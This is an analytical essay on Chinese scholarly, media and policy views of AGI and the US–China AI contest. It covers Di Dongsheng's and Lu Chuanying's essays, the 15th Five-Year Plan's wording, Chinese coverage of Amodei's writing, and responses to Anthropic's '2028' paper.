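Di is a professor and deputy dean at Renmin University's School of International Studies in Beijing. The newsletter Sinification, which translated his essay, reports that he has frequent exchanges with officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, the Foreign Ministry and other bodies. He wrote in Chinese for the university's *Overseas Monthly Report*, so the essay is better evidence of debate inside China than an article for American readers would be.

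Di, in *China's AI Strategy* (2025), compares American AI developers to Daoists in search of immortality. He writes that the developers expect a general-purpose language model to suddenly attain enlightenment and become something like a god. It would then equal or surpass the best experts in every field and keep improving itself at an accelerating rate. The result would be a "dimension reduction strike" (降维打击), a phrase from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels for what an advanced civilisation does to a backward one. Americans therefore both fear that China will reach AGI first and count on AGI to win their contest with China.

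This is a fair summary of the argument for a decisive strategic advantage. Di gives no source, so he may have taken it from an American essay, a Chinese summary of one, or a conversation with an engineer. It probably didn't come from the Action Plan, because the three priorities he lists from it are innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, not AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke noted in The Wire China (2025) that the Trump administration seemed rather sceptical of AGI, though it still talked about an AI race with China.

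Di doubts that the moment of enlightenment will come. He argues that AI may keep getting closer without ever reaching it. He calls the dream of superintelligence 一剂安慰剂 ("a dose of placebo", which his translator rendered as "copium") for an American technology sector that Chinese companies are overtaking everywhere. On this account, talk of a race reflects American anxiety, and Chinese strategists need not treat it as a threat or an invitation.

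The belief in superintelligence is older than the Chinese competition that is supposed to explain it. Aschenbrenner was already predicting superintelligence in June 2024, months before DeepSeek surprised American investors. Chinese competition may well explain the narrower question of why the idea became so useful to American companies that wanted money and political support.

Di expects the American AI boom to end as the dot-com boom did. He sees little prospect that most of the well-known companies will profit from AI, apart from Nvidia, which sells the chips. He predicts hysteria and then a crash between 2026 and 2030, and advises investors to move into gold, silver and renminbi. But a crash would prove less than he suggests, because the internet turned out not to be a delusion even though, by his own account, the NASDAQ fell more than 70% after the dot-com bubble burst.

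Di also takes AI more seriously than the placebo remark implies. Later in the essay he predicts that it will destroy jobs across the humanities, the sciences and engineering while creating few new ones, and that robots will build and repair other robots. He expects that once the economy no longer needs most people's labour, governments will give the most to whoever makes the most trouble, which he calls "distribution according to disruption" (按闹分配). Machines that could do this would meet the usual definition of AGI or come very close. Di rejects the ideas of a sudden leap and a godlike machine, but he seems to accept that AI will match people at most kinds of work.

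### A land grab in third countries

Di likens American AI to a would-be immortal and Chinese AI to a 老师傅, an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular trades. He describes a visit to MegaRobo, a company whose automated laboratories run experiments day and night. He was most impressed by the café in a corner of the factory, where two robot arms can make a thousand drinks a day and the human manager only restocks supplies.

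Di still wants China to win. He thinks the contest may ultimately depend on data and cash flow from the more than six billion people who live outside China and the United States. He therefore argues that Beijing should use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese driverless cars, household robots, medical systems and even military operational systems, at a loss if necessary. He also wants Chinese developers to keep releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt for free. Di compares this to "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's strategy in the civil war.

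Di describes the struggle over chips in similar terms. American pressure first made China pull back, the two sides have now reached a stalemate, and he expects a Chinese counterattack within about five years. He is responding mainly to the sanctions, which he sees as hostile, and worries much less about the American hope for superintelligence. He doesn't believe in that hope, but this doesn't make him any more relaxed about competing with the United States.

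Di's plan to give away Chinese models conflicts with his aim of collecting data and cash, because a foreign company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers pays nothing and sends no data back to China. He would have to get both from cars, robots and cloud services, which cost far more to give away than software does.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) describes how Chinese companies try to solve the cash problem by giving their models away to attract developers and then charging for support and integration. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. But Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that American companies earn far more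 money directly from the use of their models (Chan 2026). So Di's land grab has been more successful in downloads than in revenue.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who wrote the introduction to Di's essay, thinks he is too easy on China. She argues that China may have an AI bubble too, and calls Xi Jinping's belief that AI can fix the country's problems "no less messianic" than the American faith in superintelligence.

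### What AI Plus asks for

Di's essay appeared about a month after the policy it praises took its current form, so he was defending the policy more than proposing it. The State Council's opinions on AI Plus (2025) cover science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. In the Chinese text, the adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 that Caixin Global reported apply to new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications.

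In December 2025 the leadership's annual economic conference called for China to "deepen and expand" AI Plus, according to China Electronics News (2026), and the phrase then went into the Five-Year Plan. The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) gives examples such as forecasting renewable power output, helping doctors in local clinics and putting robots into dangerous jobs. The plan calls for China to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications (人工智能产业应用制高点), whereas the American strategies usually treat the most capable model as the commanding height.

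The plan also calls for open-source technology available worldwide and an AI cooperation platform for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. This resembles Di's advice, but Premier Li Qiang had already announced a global action plan for AI in July 2025, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone followed Di.

### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu published his comparison of the two countries in June 2026, in English on the website China-US Focus and in Chinese in the Tsinghua collection that contains Qi Haotian's essay on deterrence. The English version describes him as a fellow at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a state think tank, while the Chinese version describes him as a professor at Tongji University. The English biography may be out of date.

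In *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, Lu (2026) takes AGI more seriously as a goal than Di does. He calls it both a public good and a strategic asset. Nobody knows which technology will lead to it, when it will arrive or what it will do to society, and he thinks markets handle this much uncertainty badly. In his view, the state should make a long search affordable, politically acceptable and reasonably safe, without choosing the technology itself.

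Lu calls the American approach a "model-centric path". The government sets a strategy and pays for basic research, a few large companies build ever stronger models, and the country expects to set the world's standards through its lead. He thinks this approach can produce breakthroughs quickly, but that it concentrates data and computing power in few hands and leaves the United States little room to adjust if large models reach a limit.

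He argues that China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path" (通用基础设施道路). It treats AGI as a basic capability, like a power grid, to be built into the whole economy through shared computing networks, data systems and many practical uses. This keeps several technical routes open, but it requires extensive coordination between departments, and nobody can say when the breakthroughs will come.

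Lu insists that neither path is better, which suits an essay for readers in both countries. But he doesn't explain how computing networks and more AI in factories would produce AGI. If the American companies are right that the strongest models matter most, the Chinese path looks like a good way to use AGI after someone else invents it. Steve Hsu reported a similar attitude from his visit in 2024.

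Lu bases his account of American strategy on government documents, from a 2016 Obama administration report to the Genesis Mission, a November 2025 executive order that applied advanced models to national science projects. He reads AGI into some of them. For example, he describes the 2016 report as the start of systematic American groundwork for AGI, but the report said general AI was at least decades away.

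### Does Beijing use the term?

With Chinese documents Lu makes the opposite mistake. He writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, but several national texts contain the usual Chinese term for it or something very close:

| Date | Text | Chinese wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Data-driven mathematical models and theory of general AI, as a research topic |
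| April 2023 | Summary of a Politburo meeting | 要重视通用人工智能发展 | Attach importance to the development of general AI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan, on models and algorithms | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore development paths for general AI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan, on brain research | 构建类脑通用智能系统 | Build brain-inspired general intelligence systems |

The 2023 sentence is the most awkward for Lu, because it comes from the Politburo, the two dozen people at the top of the Party. Heide pointed out in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* (2023) that no earlier summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI. The Politburo also asked for attention to the risks. The South China Morning Post translated the term as "AGI" in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* (2023).

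Lu could reply that the summary of a meeting about the economy is not a strategic document, or that the Politburo meant something less dramatic by "general AI" than Americans do. The second reply has some support. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that a couple of months after the meeting, an opinion piece in the *People's Daily* described general AI as a system that can do several kinds of task, the opposite of specialised AI, and said it was still at an early stage.

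But Lu can't easily use that defence himself, because the first sentence of the Chinese version of his essay, published by Xiao and colleagues, equates 通用人工智能 with "Artificial General Intelligence". He may just have written the essay before the Five-Year Plan came out, since the latest document he mentions is from January 2026. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) used "artificial general intelligence" for the passage in the draft plan, so the state news agency did not hide the term from foreigners.

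Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which is slightly too strong if the 2017 plan counts. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. The mention of AGI comes at the end of a sentence that starts with AI agents and robots. In the same forum, Johanna Costigan finds the official signals on AGI tellingly sparse but thinks it also matters that they exist at all.

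A weaker version of Lu's claim is well supported. None of the four passages sets a deadline or budget for AGI, or puts an organisation in charge of it.

### The American texts that the scholars cite

Two other authors in the Tsinghua collection discuss American strategy. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, believes that Washington has moved from governing innovation to strategic competition, and that the story of "winning the AI race" now dominates its policy debate. She sees it mainly as an obstacle to cooperation on safety. The only Western work she names is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote with more than 100 other experts. She uses it as evidence on cyberattacks and biological risks.

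Qi, whose views on deterrence are close to the ideas behind MAIM, cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and an American political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Like Xiao, Di and Lu, he cites none of the American essays and scenarios about AGI.

The four may still have read these essays, and Di's idea of a godlike machine may have come from them. But a scholar who talks to ministries has good reason to prefer a document backed by officials and money to an essay by a private citizen. An American who wanted Chinese scholars to discuss an idea about AGI would probably do best to get it into a White House policy.

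None of the four is a military author, so they are a poor guide to what the People's Liberation Army thinks. They don't speak for the scientists who advise the leadership either. Gao Wen, who heads the Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was in transition from weak to strong AI. According to ChinaTalk, he also called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". That is much closer to the language used in Washington than Di's essay is.

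### Is China racing?

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the strongest claim that Beijing is serious about AGI, relying mainly on official wording and local programmes. Beijing's city government and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun founded in 2020. Inner Mongolia held a general AI contest for more than 120 companies, Anhui co-hosted one for more than 300 teams, and Shanghai started an AGI programme in April 2025.

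The contests are weak evidence. Both were about applications, and local officials and companies in China readily adopt a phrase once the leadership has used it, because money tends to follow. The measures that Beijing's city government published in 2023 are stronger evidence, because they are closer to an AGI company's research programme than to a plan for applying AI in places such as hospitals. Heide found that they included plans to pool scarce computing power, research on reasoning and AI agents, and interest in "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which means getting a model to do what people actually want.

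However, the Jamestown Foundation overstates how much the national documents concern AGI. It treats the industry ministry's support for "general large models" (通用大模型) as support for AGI, when the phrase normally means broad models of the kind behind today's chatbots. It describes the AI Plus targets as linked to AGI, although they are targets for the use of devices and agents. It quotes the 2017 plan on general AI but later states that policy in those years avoided the term. It also omits the Politburo's 2023 sentence, which would have been its best evidence.

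Interpretations of Xi's April 2025 speech to a Politburo study session depend heavily on which line is quoted. The Jamestown Foundation reads his call to "win the advantage" in AI as a tacit endorsement of AGI. But according to the headline of the state media summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi asked for AI to be strongly oriented toward applications.

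CSET, in its reply to Schmidt and Shanahan, denies that China has to choose. Besides large models and brain research, it finds Chinese support for "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, think embodied AI is the likeliest route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, a factory robot is both an application and an experiment, which would fill the gap in Lu's argument. Counting factory robots also wouldn't show whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. CSET's best evidence is about what scientists believe, and they may be much more hopeful than the officials who pay them.

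Chan told the House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He bases this on programmes and spending. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. He thinks Chinese policymakers and companies are concentrating on cheaper models, wide adoption and AI in physical products. The Brookings article makes this case in much the same words, so it adds little independent support.

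Low spending could reflect either a lack of interest in racing to AGI or a lack of means. Chan himself attributes the Chinese approach partly to a shortage of chips and capital. He also describes China's drive for its own chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like". A government that wanted AGI in the 2030s would start with chips, but so would one that only wanted to stop depending on American suppliers.

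The best evidence on this side is that Beijing, according to Brookings, limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect Chinese chipmakers after Washington relaxed its controls on the chip. This left China with fewer advanced chips, and a government that expected AGI within two or three years would have bought all it could get. The decision is strong evidence against a short race but much weaker evidence against a long one, in which a domestic chip industry might be worth several years' delay.

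In early 2025, ChinaTalk published an anonymous author's imaginary debate on the question between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer points to company founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who says "Our destination is AGI", and to the Bank of China, which promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. The Skeptic answers that the bank's money will also go to robots, new materials and biomanufacturing, and that $28 billion a year is modest compared with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, the American data centre project.

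The Skeptic's most useful evidence is a funding round by the industry ministry. After the Politburo spoke of general AI, the ministry made it a focus area, together with the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of about 100,000. Because these officials had to decide what to fund based on the Politburo's sentence, their interpretation of it is better evidence than any commentator's.

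The author finds the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but warns that the debate reflects only one moment in time. A reader who had joined Track 2 dialogues on AI commented that they had met more sceptics than believers there. The comment is anonymous but is one of the few first-hand reports about the kind of people who write strategy.

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also find no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. If racing requires such a project, the United States isn't racing either, because Congress has not funded one and the huge sums being spent there come from companies.

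Some of the disagreement is about what "racing" means. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese leaders expect machines to surpass people within years, while the Jamestown Foundation asks whether they want AGI eventually and support work on it. The answer could easily be no to the first question and yes to the second. The evidence fits a government that funds several approaches to AGI, sets no deadline for it, and puts most of its effort into spreading the AI it already has.

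Di's essay adds very little to this. If the state had a secret AGI project, he probably wouldn't know about it, and if he did, he would hardly describe it in a university's monthly report, so he would have written much the same essay either way. The essay is good evidence of what one well-connected scholar thinks of American ideas about superintelligence, and of what he could publish. Lu's mistake about the term shows that even a specialist can be wrong about published policy.

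The ChinaTalk writer would take the question more seriously if the government or large investors began concentrating resources radically while changing their public tone. The Five-Year Plan calls for officials to 论证 (usually, to study the feasibility of) building ultra-large computing clusters. It uses the same verb for an international research station on the Moon.

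## January to May 2026: Amodei's essays and a count of Chinese coverage

Di, Lu, Xiao and Qi cited American government documents but none of the American essays on AGI. Chinese tech media were much more interested in the essays. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on January 26, 2026, and AI Era posted a summary on WeChat the next day. Its writer compared powerful AI to a sword of Damocles and described Amodei as "gentle and elegant".

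AI Frontiers considers the summary faithful and earnest. The summary also introduced Amodei kindly, even though he wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China.

### What Amodei wrote about the Party

Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. In the essay's third part, he asks what a government could do if it owned such a country. He worries most about swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance of nearly all communications, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck".

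He then ranks the actors who might use these tools to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with strong AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He puts the Party first because China combines an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state with AI second only to America's. He writes that he has no animus against China and that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims.

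Amodei's case for a chip ban depends on his timetable. China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and he expects powerful AI to arrive within those years. He compares selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

A Chinese official might find two other passages worse. Amodei wants democracies to use AI to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also suggests that powerful AI could make autocracy as unworkable as the industrial revolution made feudalism. An official would have to infer only a little to read this as support for overthrowing the Chinese government.

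Amodei is generally sceptical of international agreements on AI, but he thinks governments might accept limits on its use for biological weapons, because even dictatorships don't want large-scale bioterrorism. This is the closest he comes in the essay to signalling interest in coordination, and no Chinese strategist is known to have replied to it.

### A ranking without its first entry

American readers could see Amodei's warnings about China the day the essay came out, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted them among his main warnings.

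Wall Street News (Wallstreetcn) published its Chinese translation on January 29. According to AI Frontiers, the translation omitted only the paragraph on the Party. But an English version, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), suggests that the editor cut more. It also lacks the item on AI surveillance, Amodei's remarks on TikTok as a channel for Party propaganda, and a sentence about the danger of a global totalitarian dictatorship. Amodei wrote that "beyond China" most of the less democratic countries are not leading AI players. The translation drops "beyond China".

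In the translation, the virtual Bismarck can still improve "the three aforementioned strategies", although the cuts removed one of the three.

The translation cuts the Party from the ranking but still introduces the list as being in order of severity, so democracies appear to be the actors Amodei fears most. A Chinese investor who read the whole translation carefully would come away with nearly the opposite of his view.

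The editor did keep some passages that look just as sensitive. The translation includes Amodei's remark that drones could be crucial in defending Taiwan, his support for arming democracies to defeat authoritarian regimes, and his warning that no authoritarian country should be the first to build AI that improves itself. Wallstreetcn's added introduction even mentions his call for controls on chip exports, without naming China as the target, though any Chinese investor would know.

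The English version looks like a machine translation, since it gives the title of an earlier Amodei essay in three different ways. Small differences from the Chinese text could therefore be accidents. But a machine is very unlikely to have dropped these passages by accident, because nearly all of them name China or the Party.

Wallstreetcn's cut version kept two passages that a strategist could still learn from. In one, Amodei asks readers to imagine that they are the national security adviser of a major power and have just heard about the country of geniuses. In the other, he doubts that nuclear weapons would deter the owner of such an AI, because it might find submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. Qi Haotian's work on AI and nuclear deterrence deals with a similar problem.

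Other outlets made smaller changes. The account 硅星GenAI wrote only in general terms about the misuse of AI to seize power, and a headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities" in its translation.

Some WeChat posts did mention the two countries openly. In February, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei 访谈* ("Interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei"), by the WeChat author 宝玉 (2026), summarised a podcast and listed, among the podcast's main questions, whether China and the United States could each have their own "country of geniuses". WeChat marked the post as coming from the United States, so the author may have had less to fear than an editor in Beijing.

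### Sixty-one sources

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, published a count of Chinese coverage in AI Frontiers on May 18, 2026. He had trained for two years in Cantonese and standard written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong. During a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, he collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western texts. He reports most of his results as percentages, so some of the counts below are estimates.

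| Text | Chinese sources | Sources that mention US-China competition | Duff's estimate of readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | about 10 of 19, together with the next text | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | see above | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | about 20 | about 12 (60%) | Over 1 million |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | about 22 | about 4 (18%) | Over 1 million |
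| All four | 61 | about 26 (43%) | |

Duff says only that the last two groups have "over 20 articles each". If every source counts once, together they contain 42 sources, and a split of 20 and 22 best fits his percentages. One of the two numbers may be slightly off.

These groups are small, so if one more article had mentioned the rivalry, the share for Amodei's essay would have risen from 18% to 23%. The gap between 60% and 18% is still probably real. If writers had been equally likely to mention the rivalry whichever text they covered, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. However, that calculation assumes the articles are independent, and Chinese writers on "AI 2027" seem to have copied from one another.

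Differences between the two texts could easily explain the gap. China's theft of a model is central to the plot of "AI 2027", so a writer who leaves it out has to skip several months of the story. Amodei's attack on the Party is easier to leave out because it takes up one paragraph and some scattered remarks in an essay of about 19,000 words, most of which is about other dangers. It is also more insulting than the theft story, which gives an editor a stronger reason to cut it.

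A less innocent explanation is that limits on publishing tightened between April 2025 and January 2026. The researchers who studied the first nine Chinese retellings of "AI 2027" had suggested that such tightening would be a sign that the leadership had begun to take AGI seriously. Duff's figures can't show which explanation is right, because they compare coverage of different texts at different times. Comparing 2025 and 2026 articles on "AI 2027" would be a better test.

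Duff thinks the growing coverage shows that interest in very powerful AI is rising in China. The figures give him some support, since Amodei's essay drew about as many articles in less than four months as "AI 2027" did in more than a year. But Amodei runs one of the world's best-known AI companies, so tech media would probably have covered a long essay by him whatever they thought of AGI.

### What neutral means

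About 52 of the 61 sources (85%) were neutral, which in Duff's study means they took no position on the text. He also describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is a stronger claim, because a journalist can summarise an essay without criticism when it makes a good story or when there is little time to write.

The cuts may also have made neutrality easier by removing the passages Chinese writers were most likely to object to. It would help to know how many of the roughly 26 sources that mentioned the rivalry were neutral, but Duff doesn't say.

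The best evidence of agreement comes from individual readers. One Zhihu user compared humanity to people in the back of a car discussing where to eat while the front is already over a cliff. The user clearly took the argument seriously, but Duff quotes the comment because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common the view was.

Duff seems to have coded the articles alone. Deciding whether an article is neutral, or whether a passing phrase counts as a mention of the rivalry, takes judgement, and having a second person code the same articles would have shown how much the results depend on his judgement. He also looked only for coverage of these four texts, so we can't tell from his count what share of Chinese writing on AI they inspired, or whether the same outlets gave more space to robots and chip stocks.

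Duff's sources are public media, so we can learn very little about strategists from them. The one state-backed think tank in the count discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff also counts The Paper, a state media outlet, as having picked up both "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay. At least one of The Paper's articles on "AI 2027" was AI Era's WeChat piece rather than the considered view of a state institution.

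### A million views

Duff's readership estimates are higher than the engagement that the nine-item study reported in April 2025, but the two cover different periods. Duff drew on a year of coverage, and he estimated that most of his sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The nine-item study covered only the first days after "AI 2027" was published, when two videos and a blog post about it had fewer than 1,000 views between them, and it had no figures for AI Era's article.

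The two studies can be compared only on their Zhihu figures. The thread in the first study already had 155,480 views, while Duff puts the total for threads on "AI 2027" at nearly 200,000 a year later. If his figure includes the same thread, more than three quarters of the views came early on, and people largely stopped reading about the scenario afterwards. The threads on Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views.

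The totals are rough. Only six of the 61 sources had more than 100,000 views, which together account for at least 600,000 views across all four texts. Most of the rest of the estimated total must come from dozens of articles with moderate view counts. Views also overcount readers, since someone who opened five articles on Amodei counts five times, even if they closed some after the headline.

Even if the totals are right, they don't show whether any of the readers advise the government on strategy.

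### Fear or taste

Duff suggests that the omissions may reflect self-censorship and an audience that prefers technology to geopolitics. A writer trying to please that audience would shorten the parts it finds dull, whereas a self-censoring writer would remove the dangerous parts even when there was room for them.

Wallstreetcn's translation is much more consistent with fear than with a need to save space, since it cut a paragraph on the Party but kept thousands of words on biology, labour markets and democracies' misuse of AI. The headhunting firm's change from "CCP" to "large state entities" is also consistent with fear, since the new phrase is longer and no more interesting.

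The summaries are harder to judge than the translations. 硅星GenAI's writer may have left out China out of fear, or only because he or she was summarising. AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027" left out governments in general, which fits either explanation. Fear is a fairly well supported explanation for the omissions in the translations, but taste may explain many of those in the summaries.

Duff attributes the omissions to individual writers and editors rather than state instruction. The openness of some sources counts against a general ban. The English originals are also accessible in China, but this is weaker evidence, because a government could tolerate a long English essay on a foreign website while restricting what a Chinese financial site with a mass audience can print in Chinese. Editors who had learned such restrictions would not need a new order for each essay.

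### From a WeChat summary to a policy

Duff thinks commentators may have significant influence over Chinese policymakers and important employees of AI companies. For a Western text to affect policy this way, a commentator has to read it, a government adviser has to read the commentator, and the adviser has to change a decision. Duff's sources document the first step. For the other two, he relies on Matt Sheehan's research on how foreign debates enter Chinese AI regulation.

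A closely studied case suggests that the academics matter most. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to trace the association's origins.

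The idea began with a few Chinese scientists who were already worried in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures then attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which gave the subject more standing in China. People with government connections later built the association. They included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China. In this case, a foreign idea reached the government because people officials already trusted had adopted it.

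The statement came from the organisation that Dan Hendrycks directs. It concerned a danger to everyone, and Chinese scientists could sign it. Two years later, Hendrycks and two co-authors wrote about deterring China, which led to six articles and the think tank discussion.

Even this well-connected route had limited results. The association represents China abroad and advises the government, but in mid-2025 it showed few signs of testing models or doing other safety work at home. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions. A popular summary of an American essay would normally have less influence than a former vice minister, so Duff's "may" is an important qualification. Oliver Guest co-wrote the study of the association and supervised Duff's.

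The claim about companies is more plausible. An engineer who reads in AI Era that advanced models could escape human control can act on that at work without first persuading a ministry. But Duff has no evidence of what engineers at Chinese companies read or whether it changed what they did.

In April 2026, several Chinese sites carried a commentary on Bernie Sanders' panel on existential risk. It stressed his concerns and his proposal for an international treaty similar to Cold War nuclear agreements. The commentary was closer to a coordination signal than most of the coverage Duff found, and it may have spread because Sanders had invited two Chinese scholars and was proposing an agreement instead of a contest.

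Duff also advises Western participants in Track 2 dialogues to assume that tech-literate Chinese participants know the Western ideas about very powerful AI. They could then spend less time explaining how a system might escape control. It would be risky to assume that Chinese participants also know the Western ideas about strategy, because most of the coverage he found leaves out the rivalry.

### "2028"

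Anthropic published *2028* four days before Duff's study appeared. The whole paper is about China, so an editor could not make it safe by removing a paragraph.

In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models. By 2028 the best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China gets comparable ones only in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects such a lead to deter aggression and to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

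In the second scenario, Washington does too little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China adopts them faster at home and sells them cheaply abroad. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, and the Chinese military's hackers use AI to get into more foreign infrastructure.

Anthropic bases its case for acting quickly mostly on chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that a close race would push companies and governments in both countries to neglect safety.

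A Chinese reader who knew *Situational Awareness* might find the first scenario more alarming than Anthropic intended. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive, and the scenario's lead of 12 to 24 months falls within that range. Anthropic proposes no attack, writes that it hopes for peaceful relations, and rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. But it wants to "lock in" the lead, and a planner in Beijing could not rely on a company's good intentions to limit what an American government did with that lead.

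Anthropic also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst's reaction to Mythos Preview, the model it had released to selected partners in April. The analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had set up an automatic Gatling gun. This alarm at an American model fits the idea that Beijing is more likely to respond to what American AI can do than to what Americans write about it.

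### An answer from a state newspaper

The paper came out while Donald Trump was visiting Beijing, as the Indian news site ThePrint noted, and technology was on the agenda for his talks with Xi Jinping. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* calls the timing no coincidence. If Anthropic did time the paper to coincide with the summit, it was more likely trying to influence the American side, which could still loosen the chip controls.

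The clearest Chinese reply came 16 days later in the English edition of *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, Liang and Hu (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed", probably referring to the summit. They complained that Anthropic had advised Washington to slow China's AI development instead of advocating dialogue and cooperation.

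That is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic does support safety talks with Chinese experts. But it thinks the talks will go best when the United States is far ahead, and Liang and Hu could reasonably have called this a poor basis for dialogue.

In their reply, they treat the paper as a threat, though their tone is fairly confident. The headline attributes the paper to American anxiety, much as Di Dongsheng had said that the dream of superintelligence comforts a worried industry. If hostile proposals come from a rival that is afraid of losing, China has less reason to change course in response.

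The print article named its authors, while Science and Technology Daily's online version (2026), dated June 10, credited only "Staff Reporters". Both versions were written in English for foreigners, so the article is little evidence of what officials were telling one another. There is no known reply to the paper from a Chinese ministry or scholar in May 2026.

### Jeffrey Ding's own criticism

About two weeks after the paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding, an American academic, criticised it in issue 360 of ChinAI. The issue contains no translation and no evidence of how Chinese strategists read Anthropic.

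Ding attacks seven assumptions in the paper and compares Anthropic's confidence in them to religious dogma. One is that only the next two years matter. In January 2025, Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, but the date had since moved to 2028. Ding jokes that AGI has been two years away for as long as he has worked on the subject.

Ding's better argument is about what happens after a powerful model exists. Anthropic expects a military to start using a new AI capability within weeks, but Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

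In his footnotes, Ding concedes "some validity" to the claim that the Party would have had first access to a Chinese model like Mythos, because Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities might require companies to report what they find. He is less convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and mentions a theoretical study in which extra competitors can raise or lower the danger depending on how capable they are.

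One reader objected that Ding doesn't take seriously the chance that AI will improve very fast by helping to build its successors. The criticism is fair, because electricity did not design better electrical equipment, so its history may be a poor guide to AI that does research. Ding answers with an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up that code. The experiment shows that organisations need time to adapt, but such problems could shrink quickly as the models improve.

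The disagreement over dates affects the case for chip controls. If powerful AI arrives by 2028, a Chinese chip industry that catches up in the 2030s will be too late to matter, and the controls will do the United States little harm. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, as Ding expects, the controls may mainly encourage China to build an industry that Washington can't restrict. Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip fit Ding's timetable much better than Anthropic's.

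## May to December 2026: From essays to talks between governments

While Ding and Anthropic disagreed about how soon AI would change the balance of power, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced the agreement on May 19, 2026, four days after Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15. His statement, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gave no date or agenda.

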